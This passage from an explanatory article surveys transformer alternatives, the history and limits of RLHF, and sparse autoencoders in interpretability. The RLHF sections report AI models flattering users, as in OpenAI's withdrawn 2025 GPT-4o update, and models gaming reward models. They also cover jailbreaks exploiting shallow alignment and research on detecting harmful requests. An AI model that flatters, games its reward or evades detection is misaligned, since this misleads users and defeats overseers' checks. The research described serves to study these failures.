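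Newer versions reduce this interference by first computing what the memory already returns for the new key, here 9.4, and storing only the missing 0.6. The memory becomes (5.36, 8.48), and the query returns 5.36. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (Hartl, Zólyomi and colleagues, 2026) traces this correction to Widrow and Hoff's learning rule of 1960. Even with this correction, if keys have 128 numbers, one head can store at most 128 values without interference, however long the text.

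State-space models also carry a state of fixed size, but take their update rule from the mathematics of systems that change over time. In the simplest case, the new state is *a* times the old state plus *b* times the input. If *a* is 0.9, about 0.003 percent of a token's contribution remains after 100 more tokens. Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao published in 2023, adjusts the update to each input, which lets it retain an important token for longer. Linear attention and state-space models avoid the step that forced older recurrent networks to train one token at a time, so they can make good use of graphics chips.

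Models with a fixed-size memory are weak at exact recall. If a prompt contains a phone book followed by a request for one person's number, such a model must have kept that number in memory before it read the request. A transformer can use attention to look back at the original entry. Simran Arora and colleagues found in *Zoology* (2023) that a transformer with 70 million weights recalled such pairs better than a model without attention that had 1.4 billion weights. The larger model was of a related type that combines tokens through filters.

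A few attention layers make up for much of this weakness. In 2024 Nvidia researchers trained several models with 8 billion weights on the same data. The pure Mamba models matched the transformer on many tasks but did worse when they had to copy from the prompt. A hybrid model, with attention in about 7 percent of its layers, beat the transformer on all 12 standard tasks, by an average of 2.65 points.

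### Hybrid models in 2026

Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, tracked how far developers had adopted such designs. The researchers, who work at the Chinese company Alibaba, examined 59 documented releases from 14 model families up to 22 September 2026 and could classify 58 of them:

| Period | Releases | One mechanism throughout | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
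| 2022–2023 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 2024–2025 | 25 | 16 | 9 (36%) |
| 2026 | 27 | 10 | 17 (63%) |

Tan and colleagues chose the releases by hand, so the percentages are not market shares. They also define hybrids broadly enough to include models that combine full attention with sliding-window attention, in which each token can draw only on a fixed number of recent tokens. These models take less computation to run than ordinary transformers but have no recurrent memory.

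A September 2026 comparison covered eleven high-scoring models whose weights anyone can download. Nine are hybrids, but only five of these contain linear attention. The other four combine different kinds of attention that restrict or compress what each token can draw on. All eleven can still look up individual earlier tokens rather than relying on a fixed-size memory alone.

The largest of the eleven is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. *Kimi K3* (2026), its technical report, describes a model with 2.8 trillion weights that accepts inputs of up to a million tokens. According to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*, it has full attention in every fourth layer and in the last one. Other hybrids have different proportions:

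| Model | Layers with full attention | Mechanism in the other layers |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 24, about a quarter | Linear attention |
| Qwen3.5-27B (Alibaba) | 16 of 64 | Linear attention |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 18 of 36 | Sliding-window attention |
| Nemotron 3 Nano (Nvidia) | 6 of 29 | State-space (Mamba-2) |

The Nemotron figures leave out layers that process each token separately. Moonshot says K3's new design and training methods make it about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as its predecessor, but so many things changed at once that it is unknown how much of the gain came from linear attention.

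The remaining full-attention layers still account for much of the computing power needed to run hybrid models. Batista, Vatai and Wahib (2026), in *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining*, restricted these layers to recent tokens, the start of the text and the passages most relevant to the current query. With 256,000 tokens of context, two Qwen3.5 models generated text about 2.2 times as fast, and average accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of the original. The accuracy tests only used inputs of up to 64,000 tokens, so it is uncertain whether accuracy holds at 256,000.

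Some developers have also returned to full attention. MiniMax, another Chinese company, moved from a linear-attention hybrid to full attention in every layer, and then to a mixture of full attention and a version that searches only selected parts of the text. MiniMax said it dropped linear attention in 2025 because the hybrid did well on common benchmarks but worse on complex multi-step reasoning, and because the supporting software was less mature. Both the quality of the method and the advantages of established tools therefore affected its choice.

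Much less is known about the leading closed models, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google largely keep their designs secret. When Moonshot announced K3, it acknowledged that the model trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall (Kimi, 2026). Outsiders don't know whether those two stronger models are also hybrids.

### The bet between Frankle and Rush

In 2022 Jonathan Frankle, then at Harvard, publicly bet Rush that a "Transformer-like" model would still hold the best results on most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027. Rush took the other side because he was impressed by S4, an early state-space model that Gu had helped develop, and hoped that a small laboratory could still come up with something radically new. By October 2022 he already expected to lose. He described the bet as being as much about the sociology of science as about language processing.

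Neither side appears to have conceded by early December 2026. Forecasters had been fairly confident that Frankle would win, but to different degrees. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a 2024 question about whether transformers would still lead on most language benchmarks stood at 98 percent in November 2025, with 19 participants. Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a play-money market, was at 64 percent in April 2026. Some of the gap may reflect doubt about what "Transformer-like" means, since the two questions covered almost the same event.

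A trader on the Manifold market reported asking Rush about mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their sub-networks for each token. Rush replied that they count as transformers if the sub-networks do. For hybrids there is no such answer from either man. Another Manifold market, on whether the first artificial general intelligence will be a transformer, counts any model in which attention does most of the work of combining tokens. It includes linear attention but excludes state-space models. A third Manifold market says that hybrids with transformer components do not end the transformer's dominance. The choice of rule decides the result:

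| Rule for "Transformer-like" | Kimi K3 | Nemotron 3 Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention in most layers that combine tokens | No | No |
| Any attention, including linear, in most of those layers | Yes | No |
| Full attention in at least some layers | Yes | Yes |

The middle rule classifies two models differently even though they work in much the same way. In 2024 Dao and Gu showed that Mamba-2, the mechanism in Nemotron, is mathematically equivalent to a form of linear attention. Even if Frankle and Rush agreed on a rule, they might struggle to apply it to the best closed models without knowing how those models work.

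### Is the lock-in dissolving?

The strongest sign that the transformer's dominance is weakening is that switching to other designs is getting easier. K3's linear attention was incompatible with the usual method of reusing stored results across requests that begin with the same text, so Moonshot wrote new code for this and contributed it to vLLM, a widely used free program for running models. An early version of K3 did most of the team's optimisation of low-level code for the chips. If AI systems can write such code cheaply, unusual designs will lose one of their main disadvantages.

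Developers can also convert a trained transformer to linear attention. Batista and colleagues cite a conversion of a model with 405 billion weights that took 454 GPU hours, compared with about 31 million to train the original. But a smaller model converted the same way could find a password in a text of 8,000 tokens only if the conversion had included training on that task.

The same changes could also be described as the transformer absorbing its rivals. The hybrids keep the stacked layers, the separate processing of each token and most of the training methods. Hartl and colleagues present their new linear-attention design as a direct replacement for the attention layer in a transformer, and Dao and Gu designed Mamba-2 to use the large matrix multiplications that graphics chips do well. The alternatives that spread were the ones that fitted existing models and chips.

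The evidence favours absorption for the overall design and the hardware. Lock-in has clearly weakened among open-weight models for the narrower choice of using full attention in every layer. Longer inputs made full attention require more computation, while the alternatives improved and developers found that they could combine them with full attention. No single outside shock explains the change.

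The delay probably did little harm at first. Hartl and colleagues note that linear attention becomes faster than full attention only from about 8,000 tokens, and GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020, accepted just 2,048. The harm may have grown once companies began offering much longer inputs around 2023, but the early versions of linear attention recalled less than the current ones. Some of the ideas needed to improve them came from people who had worked on recurrent networks long before the transformer. Hartl and colleagues trace linear attention to a proposal Schmidhuber published in 1992, and their co-author Sepp Hochreiter worked with Schmidhuber to develop the most successful recurrent network of the 1990s.

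## Reinforcement learning from human feedback, 2017 to 2026

A transformer that has only learned to predict text makes a poor assistant. *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (Millière, 2025) points out that the original GPT-3 often responded to a factual question by repeating it or writing variations on it. The usual remedy came to include reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that get high scores from another model trained to predict human preferences. Researchers concerned about AI safety developed much of the method. By 2023 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all used it, according to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023). Developers have since changed or replaced several of its parts.

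### Learning a goal from comparisons

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to earn more. Somebody has to define the reward, which is easy for a video game with points but hard for a task such as tidying a table.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) had people define the goal by comparing examples. A person watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot and picked the better clip in each pair. A neural network, called the reward model, learned to predict these choices, and the robot's controller trained on the predicted rewards. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated robot called Hopper could do repeated backflips.

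The team, from OpenAI and DeepMind, chose comparisons because nobody can demonstrate a backflip in a robot's body, and because people compared clips more consistently than they scored them. The team needed the reward model because reinforcement learning can take thousands of hours of experience, far more than a person can watch. People judged less than 1 percent of what the programs did. For the Atari games, five hours of judgements would have cost about $36 at the American minimum wage, and the computing about $25.

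The reward model uses a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If it gives two outputs the rewards *r*(A) and *r*(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

e^(*r*(A)) / (e^(*r*(A)) + e^(*r*(B))).

With rewards of 2 for A and 1 for B, the predicted chance that the person chooses A is 73 percent. Training then widens the gap between the rewards a little if the person chooses A and narrows it if they choose B. The prediction depends only on this gap, so adding 10 to both rewards doesn't change it. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

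The experiments also gave an early warning that a reward model could capture only part of the goal. This happened when the researchers collected comparisons only at the start of training. In the tennis-like game Pong, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to endless rallies. Collecting new comparisons as the program's behaviour changed helped prevent this.

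### InstructGPT

OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three steps:

1. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 comparisons. The team trained a reward model on these.
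3. The model answered about 31,000 further prompts, and reinforcement learning adjusted it to earn higher predicted rewards.

The last step includes a penalty for drifting from the model that the first step produced. For a prompt *x* and an answer *y*, training maximises the average of

*r*(*x*, *y*) − *β* ln(π(*y*|*x*) / π₀(*y*|*x*)).

Here π is the probability that the model now gives the answer, π₀ is the probability before reinforcement learning, and *β* is the penalty weight. If *β* is 0.1 and an answer has become four times as likely, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 4, or about 0.14. Training includes the penalty because a reward model is reliable only for text similar to its training examples. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which language models trained without the penalty learned to write nonsense that scored well.

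Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They preferred the 175-billion-weight version of InstructGPT to GPT-3 85 percent of the time, or 71 percent when GPT-3 had a carefully written prompt. On tasks where the answer should use only the text supplied, InstructGPT made up facts 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3.

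Raters who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the contractors who had supplied it, which suggests that the con­tractors were not simply approving of their own work. Ratings improved after supervised fine-tuning and again after reinforcement learning, so the comparisons explain only part of the improvement.

### Why it became the default

RLHF made language models usable as products. In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with RLHF. Competitors could collect the data they needed by hiring people to rate answers, without defining a good answer in advance.

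Reinforcement learning from human feedback also took much less computation than training a larger model. Training the largest InstructGPT model with reinforcement learning took 60 petaflop/s-days, less than 2 percent of the 3,640 used for GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, more work on alignment was a better investment than a larger model. They also worried about an "alignment tax", a loss of ability that would discourage companies from using a safety method. InstructGPT at first did worse than GPT-3 on some standard language tests, but mixing ordinary text prediction into the training recovered most of the loss.

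Safety and commercial aims therefore coincided. The same training that made a model follow instructions could teach it to refuse dangerous requests, so a safety team that improved the training also improved the product. Preference training also benefited from Arthur's increasing returns. Anthropic released a set of its human comparisons, known as HH-RLHF, which researchers were still using in 2026. Anyone with a new idea about preference training could start with data like this, but someone with a different approach had to collect their own.

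### What received less attention

Several other ways to convey human goals to machines already existed. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described in 2000, infers a reward from a person's behaviour. If a driver always takes the longer road past the sea, the program might infer that the driver values the view. The method requires someone who can perform the task, and it infers the wrong reward if the program has a wrong model of how people make mistakes.

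Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced assistance games in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In these games, a person and a machine both try to maximise the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is, so the machine has a reason to ask. For example, a machine might assign a 60 percent chance to a guest wanting tea and a 40 percent chance to coffee. If the right drink is worth 1, the wrong one is worth 0, and asking subtracts 0.1, then serving tea without asking is worth 0.6 on average and asking first is worth 0.9.

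Two proposals from 2018 concern tasks that people cannot judge unaided. In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides who won, on the theory that a flaw is easier to notice once an opponent has pointed it out. In amplification, a person breaks a hard question into easier ones, AI assistants answer those, and a model learns to reproduce the combined answer. Repeating the process should allow the model to handle harder questions.

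Some of these ideas were compatible with RLHF. Christiano and colleagues called their method a special case of the assistance game, in which the person can only state preferences. Christiano also helped develop debate and amplification, and Ouyang and colleagues described RLHF as a building block for such proposals. They acknowledged that improving current models did not directly address problems that arise only with AI systems more capable than people, but valued being able to see what worked. Companies clearly adopted RLHF first, but there is much less evidence that it drew researchers away from the alternatives, so it may have outgrown them more than it crowded them out.

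### When raters split 60 to 40

RLHF has a blind spot that better data cannot remove. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and 60 percent of raters prefer the first. The method turns this into a trained model as follows:

1. The reward model has to predict 60 percent, so the gap between the two rewards must be ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41.
2. The model that best satisfies the training objective gives each answer with a probability proportional to π₀ × e^(*r*/*β*).
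3. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the gap becomes 0.405/0.1 = 4.05, and e^4.05 is about 57.7. This is the same as 1.5¹⁰.
4. If the model started out giving both answers equally often, it now gives the majority's answer 57.7 times as often as the other, or about 98 percent of the time.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, proved the general result and report that developers usually set the weight between 0.01 and 0.1. The outcome also depends on where the model starts:

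| Penalty weight | Majority's answer, from an even start | Majority's answer, if the model first gave it 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 87% |
| 0.01 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

The trained model reproduces the raters' split only if the weight is 1 and the starting model gives both answers equally often. A high weight creates the opposite problem, because the starting model's bias can then outweigh the raters' preferences. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) considers starting models that give one answer 99 percent of the time. With a weight of 1, such a model would still give that answer more than 98 percent of the time after training, even if 60 percent of raters preferred the other.

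Sharpening the majority's view is often useful. If 60 percent of raters recognise the correct answer to an arithmetic problem, a model that gives it 98 percent of the time is better than one that copies their error rate. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed on 37 percent of the comparisons in HH-RLHF, and that much of this may be random error. But the reward model fits a single reward and treats disagreement as noise, whether the raters were careless or came from two groups who want different things.

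It also loses information about how strongly people feel. Casper and colleagues imagine an output A that is always worth 1 to a rater, and an output B that is worth 10, but the rater notices B's value only 40 percent of the time and otherwise sees it as worthless. B is worth at least 4 on average, yet A wins 60 percent of the comparisons.

The same sharpening makes writing repetitive. When Slocum and colleagues asked a preference-trained model for two-sentence stories about a doctor, it kept using the same name. They propose dividing the penalty into two parts, one that keeps the model close to its starting point and one that rewards variety. One setting should in theory reproduce the raters' split, but text quality fell when they increased variety too much, so they recommend a compromise.

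The calculation describes the ideal end point, which real training only approaches. A developer can offer raters a third option, such as an answer that explains both views or asks what the user needs. If most raters prefer that answer, RLHF will train the model to give it. The machine in the tea example asks because it is uncertain about the guest, whereas a model trained with RLHF asks only if raters rewarded asking in similar cases.

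### Problems listed in 2023

Casper and colleagues collected the known problems with RLHF and sorted them into those that better practice could solve and those that would require a different method. The second group included the majority problem and the difficulty of judging hard tasks. In one experiment they cite, people checking summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. In another, a robot hand that was supposed to reach for an object instead learned to move between the object and the camera, because this looked the same on screen.

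Both examples reflect a difference between what people approve of and what benefits them. A reward model learns to predict approval. Reinforcement learning then searches for answers with high predicted approval, including any that get it by sounding confident or agreeing with the rater. Casper and colleagues wanted developers to combine RLHF with other safeguards that fail in different ways, but warned that this might be difficult because many of the problems also affect other methods.

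### The GPT-4o update

On 28 April 2025 OpenAI started to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users. The update also validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had finished releasing it three days earlier. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used more recent data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

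Standard evaluations did not detect the problem, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and decided to trust the users' ratings. It later called this the wrong decision, added tests for flattery and said it would treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release.

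The incident is good evidence that optimising for immediate approval can make a model worse for the users who give that approval. It is weaker evidence against RLHF in general because, by OpenAI's account, another reward signal had been preventing the flattery. OpenAI could have foreseen the problem, since its staff had already discussed the risk of flattery in GPT-4o and researchers had been measuring flattery in language models since 2022.

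### Where flattery comes from

Later research has complicated the explanation that raters like flattery and RLHF amplifies it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that the training amplifies whichever tendency the reward model scores higher. Suppose a model endorses a user's false belief 30 percent of the time, and the reward model scores every such answer 0.2 higher than a correction. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the ideal trained model endorses the belief 76 percent of the time. If the reward model scores those answers 0.2 lower instead, the figure falls to about 5 percent.

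The researchers tested whether reward models favour agreement or correction in practice. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. When the researchers sampled several answers from a model and kept the one with the highest reward, agreement increased on those questions and decreased on the others. They also derived the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop the increase. Using this penalty requires a reliable way to detect agreement, and the model might learn to evade detection during training.

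Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) examined the human comparisons in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They counted how often the preferred answer was more agreeable than its rival and subtracted how often it was less agreeable. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in votes from the website Chatbot Arena, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset whose raters came from five countries. Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Who the raters are and what they are asked to judge therefore matter a great deal.

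*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. It measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, how often it sided with the user's stated opinion, and how often it flattered people who asked for personal advice.

| Measure | Model | After text prediction | After imitating examples | After preference training | Final model |
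|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons correct answer | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Sides with opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Flatters in personal advice | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
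| | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training increased flattery in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Most of the flattery was present before preference training. The largest increase after the imitation stage was in OLMo 3, from 81.8 to 93.5 percent, during a final stage of training that used automatically checked answers and no human ratings.

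These results do not rule out RLHF as a cause of flattery. None of the three models used a separate reward model in its preference stage. Developers, including OpenAI, also often train new models to imitate answers from existing ones, so some of the flattery learned at that stage may come from older models that had been through preference training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that one group had earlier found flattery in models trained only on text prediction, but that a later test of OpenAI's models of that kind did not reproduce the finding. The safest conclusion is that preference training can amplify flattery but is not its only source.

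### Shallow alignment

Millière makes a different criticism. Developers usually train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and these norms can conflict. For example, a request for dangerous instructions might be presented as part of a story, so that refusing seems unhelpful. People can consider which norm matters more. Millière thinks preference training only strengthens tendencies to respond in certain ways to certain kinds of prompt, and an attacker can look for a prompt that triggers the wrong one. He calls this shallow alignment, and argues that models trained to reason step by step still have the problem.

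The success of such attacks shows that the training has not been reliable. It is weaker evidence that models cannot learn to weigh norms against each other, since training could also strengthen a tendency to deliberate. The criticism applies equally to training on an AI system's ratings, so replacing the human raters would not address it.

### How central RLHF still is

Yang and colleagues describe a nearly standard training sequence for modern language models: text prediction, imitation of example answers, and preference training, sometimes followed by reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. Preference training therefore remains common, but the InstructGPT version is now one of several. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it combined many reward signals, for whether answers were correct, helpful, safe, popular with users and consistent with its Model Spec, which describes how its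 models should behave. The leading companies disclose too little about how they weight their reward signals to show how much human ratings still contribute to their newest models.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, adjusts the language model directly, without a separate reward model, making the preferred answer in each pair more likely and the other less likely. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that the resulting model contains an implicit reward, *β* ln(π/π₀). In the 60 to 40 example, DPO stops adjusting when the implicit rewards of the two answers differ by 0.41. If the answers start out equally likely and the weight *β* is 0.1, this happens when the model gives the majority's answer 98 percent of the time. DPO is simpler to run than RLHF, but it suppresses the minority's answer to the same degree.

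In 2022 Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, which replaces human raters with a model that compares answers according to written principles. Its choices train the reward model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes this as an alternative source of preferences. Written principles are easier to inspect and revise than the habits of hundreds of contractors, but someone still has to choose them, and an AI judge can misapply them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with AI judges told to emphasise values such as supportiveness and empathy. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than when the judges played those values down. The researchers had selected values likely to have this effect, and values chosen at random changed the results in both directions.

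Automatically checkable rewards depart further from RLHF because they don't depend on raters' opinions. A program compares a mathematical answer with the known solution, or runs code against a set of tests. If a model writes eight solutions and two are correct, the correct ones score 1 and the others 0, for an average of 0.25. Training then makes the two above-average solutions more likely and the other six less likely. Shapira and colleagues point out that if such a reward favours a bad answer, somebody has specified the check incorrectly, whereas a reward model that favours flattery may be predicting its raters accurately. Such checks work well for proofs, but no program can verify whether advice to a grieving person was good.

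Developers can also intervene during the first stage of training. In a 2021 experiment cited by Ouyang and colleagues, Helen Ngo and others removed documents from the training text if a model calculated that they were likely to lead to certain harmful phrases. The resulting models produced less harmful text but were slightly worse at predicting language. Yang and colleagues recommend selecting data more carefully from the beginning, since much of the flattery they measured appeared before preference training.

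### Does a score still stand for what people want?

Most of these successors change who or what supplies the number, but keep RLHF's central assumption that a number can represent what people want and that a higher number is better. Filtering training text usually depends on a score too, although the score is only used to select what the model reads, and the model does not learn to maximise it. Imitating examples is the main exception because it needs no ranking of good and bad answers, but it largely limits the model to what the people or models who wrote the examples could do.

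How much this matters depends on the task. A score for a computer-checked proof is very close to what a mathematician wants. For political questions or personal advice, a single number hides disagreements and rewards whatever pleases the judge. Using several scores helps if they fail in different ways. OpenAI's main reward signal helped in this way until the company weakened it. An assistance game would treat each rating as evidence about an uncertain goal, but it would still assume that the person has a reward function.

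RLHF is therefore more like the transformer than like expert systems. Developers have replaced its parts one at a time, but they still train a general model and then push it towards higher scores. Choosing RLHF in 2022 was reasonable, since it worked in real products and the alternatives had not been shown to. Nobody knows whether debate or assistance games would have done better with the same investment, and RLHF's commercial success gave companies little reason to find out.

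## Sparse autoencoders in interpretability research, 2023 to 2026

RLHF changes what a language model writes but reveals little about how the model arrives at it. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to find out by studying the numbers inside the network. Many safety researchers hope it will expose models that behave well only when they are being tested. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Neel Nanda, one of the field's founders, writes that it grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. From late 2023 many of them worked on the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to rewrite a model's internal activity as a small number of active features that researchers hope people can read. In March 2025 Nanda's team at Google DeepMind gave SAE research a lower priority after much simpler methods had outperformed SAEs.

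### How a sparse autoencoder works

For each token, every layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers called activations. The individual units that produce these numbers are hard to interpret because they tend to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a model represents more concepts than it has units, so a concept corresponds to a particular combination of units, called a direction.

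Suppose a layer has only two units. Arabic text moves their activations in the direction (1, 0), recipes in the direction (0, 1) and scientific citations in the direction (0.6, 0.8). The first unit therefore responds to both Arabic and citations. If the activations are (3, 4), the text might contain Arabic and a recipe, or just a citation.

An SAE chooses between such explanations by assuming that only a few concepts are present at once. Its encoder turns the activations into a much longer list of features, most of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each active feature by that feature's direction and adds up the results, to reconstruct the original activations. In a common version, training minimises

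squared reconstruction error + *λ* × (sum of the features),

where *λ* sets the price of using features. With *λ* at 0.1, the example gives:

| Explanation of (3, 4) | Reconstruction | Squared error | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic 3, recipe 4 | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Citation 5 | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Citation 4.95 | (2.97, 3.96) | 0.0025 | 0.495 | 0.4975 |

The autoencoder selects the citation feature, although the penalty makes its value slightly too small. Some later designs avoid this by keeping a fixed number of the largest feature values instead of penalizing their size.

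A real SAE also has to learn the directions, and it does so without labels for what they mean. To label a feature, researchers usually show a language model some texts in which the feature is strongly active and others in which it is not, and ask what the first group has in common. They can also use the feature to steer the model being studied. Raising the citation feature by 5 adds (3, 4) to the activations, which should make the model write more citations.

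### From two papers to public libraries

In autumn 2023, Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, and a group at Anthropic led by Trenton Bricken, reported that SAEs trained on small language models found features with clear meanings, such as one for Arabic text. In May 2024, Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. The best-known result was a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that researchers could amplify until the chatbot mentioned the bridge in every answer (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025, *Position*).

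Other laboratories also took up SAEs. Google DeepMind's interpretability team said in a progress update that its two main goals were to apply SAEs to larger models and to do basic research on them. In August 2024 the company released Gemma Scope, a free collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. The website Neuronpedia let anyone browse the features and their labels. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that this ready-made labelling gave SAEs a practical advantage over ordinary classifiers. Within about a year, SAEs were therefore benefiting from the increasing returns that Arthur described.

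Kantamneni and colleagues also list eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Since nobody knows which features a language model uses, researchers mostly compared designs by how accurately they reconstructed the activations with a given number of active features. In late 2025, Nanda's team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had been unclear what a better score meant. Lower error was better, but nobody knew how low it had to be for an SAE to be useful.

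### Three comparisons with simpler methods

In January 2025, Wu, Arora and colleagues at Stanford tested SAEs on two practical tasks in *AxBench*. They took 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in each of two Gemma 2 models, from Neuronpedia's labels for SAE features. The first task was to detect whether a text contained a concept. The score is the chance that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The second task was to steer the model into including the concept in an answer. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the concept, relevance and fluency, and a zero on any of these made the overall score zero.

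| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Light fine-tuning (LoRA) | – | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Difference in means takes the average activations for texts with the concept, subtracts the average for texts without it, and uses the result as a direction. It beat SAEs on both tasks. Wu and colleagues attributed the SAEs' results partly to poor labels. The last row supports this explanation for detection, since choosing features with labelled examples closed most of the gap, but doing so did not improve steering.

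Kantamneni and colleagues looked for conditions in which SAEs ought to help. They trained classifiers on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, using either a model's activations or up to 128 SAE features. They made the tasks harder by supplying few examples, making one answer rare, corrupting some labels or changing the kind of text. Where the validation data were reliable, they picked the method that scored best on those data, first from a set of ordinary methods and then from the same set with SAEs added. Adding SAEs did not improve the final test score on average.

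A feature's readable label can mislead. One feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with a score of 0.99, but its score fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the texts into French, because it responded to the English words rather than the idea.

The comparison also shows how much the results depend on the choice of baseline. SAE classifiers that used only the last token of each text won on 2.2 percent of the datasets. On a sample of 60 datasets, SAE classifiers that could use every token won 19.6 percent of the time against ordinary classifiers that still had only the last token. When the ordinary classifiers could also use every token, the SAE classifiers won 8.7 percent of the time. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers recalled being "initially tricked by promising results" several times before a stronger baseline removed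 the advantage.

In the third test, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect users who were asking for harmful help. They trained classifiers on about 4,000 prompts, some of them disguised with jailbreaks, which are additions meant to get round a model's refusals. Others made a harmless request about harmful text, such as counting its words. The final test used 3,850 prompts from different sources, with new jailbreaks and new harmless requests. The team had predicted that classifiers using a few readable features would handle this change better than a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of all the activations, as a perceptron unit does with its inputs.

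The linear probe for harmful intent scored 0.999 on the new prompts. A single SAE feature could not fit even the training examples. About 20 features together did well on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse on the new ones, and training the SAE further on conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse on the SAE's reconstruction than on the original activations, so the reconstruction had lost some relevant information. Smith and colleagues could not tell whether the model did not represent harmful intent as one concept or the SAE had failed to learn it, but either would make SAEs a poor tool for detecting it.

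The DeepMind researchers announced the result in March 2025 and said they would set aside basic SAE research for the time being. They suspected that the field was "over-invested" in SAEs, though they did not call them useless. They also based their conclusion on the two other comparisons and on an earlier failed attempt to use SAEs to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. These studies were not fully independent, since Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both the DeepMind test and the one by Kantamneni and colleagues.

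### Searching without knowing the answer

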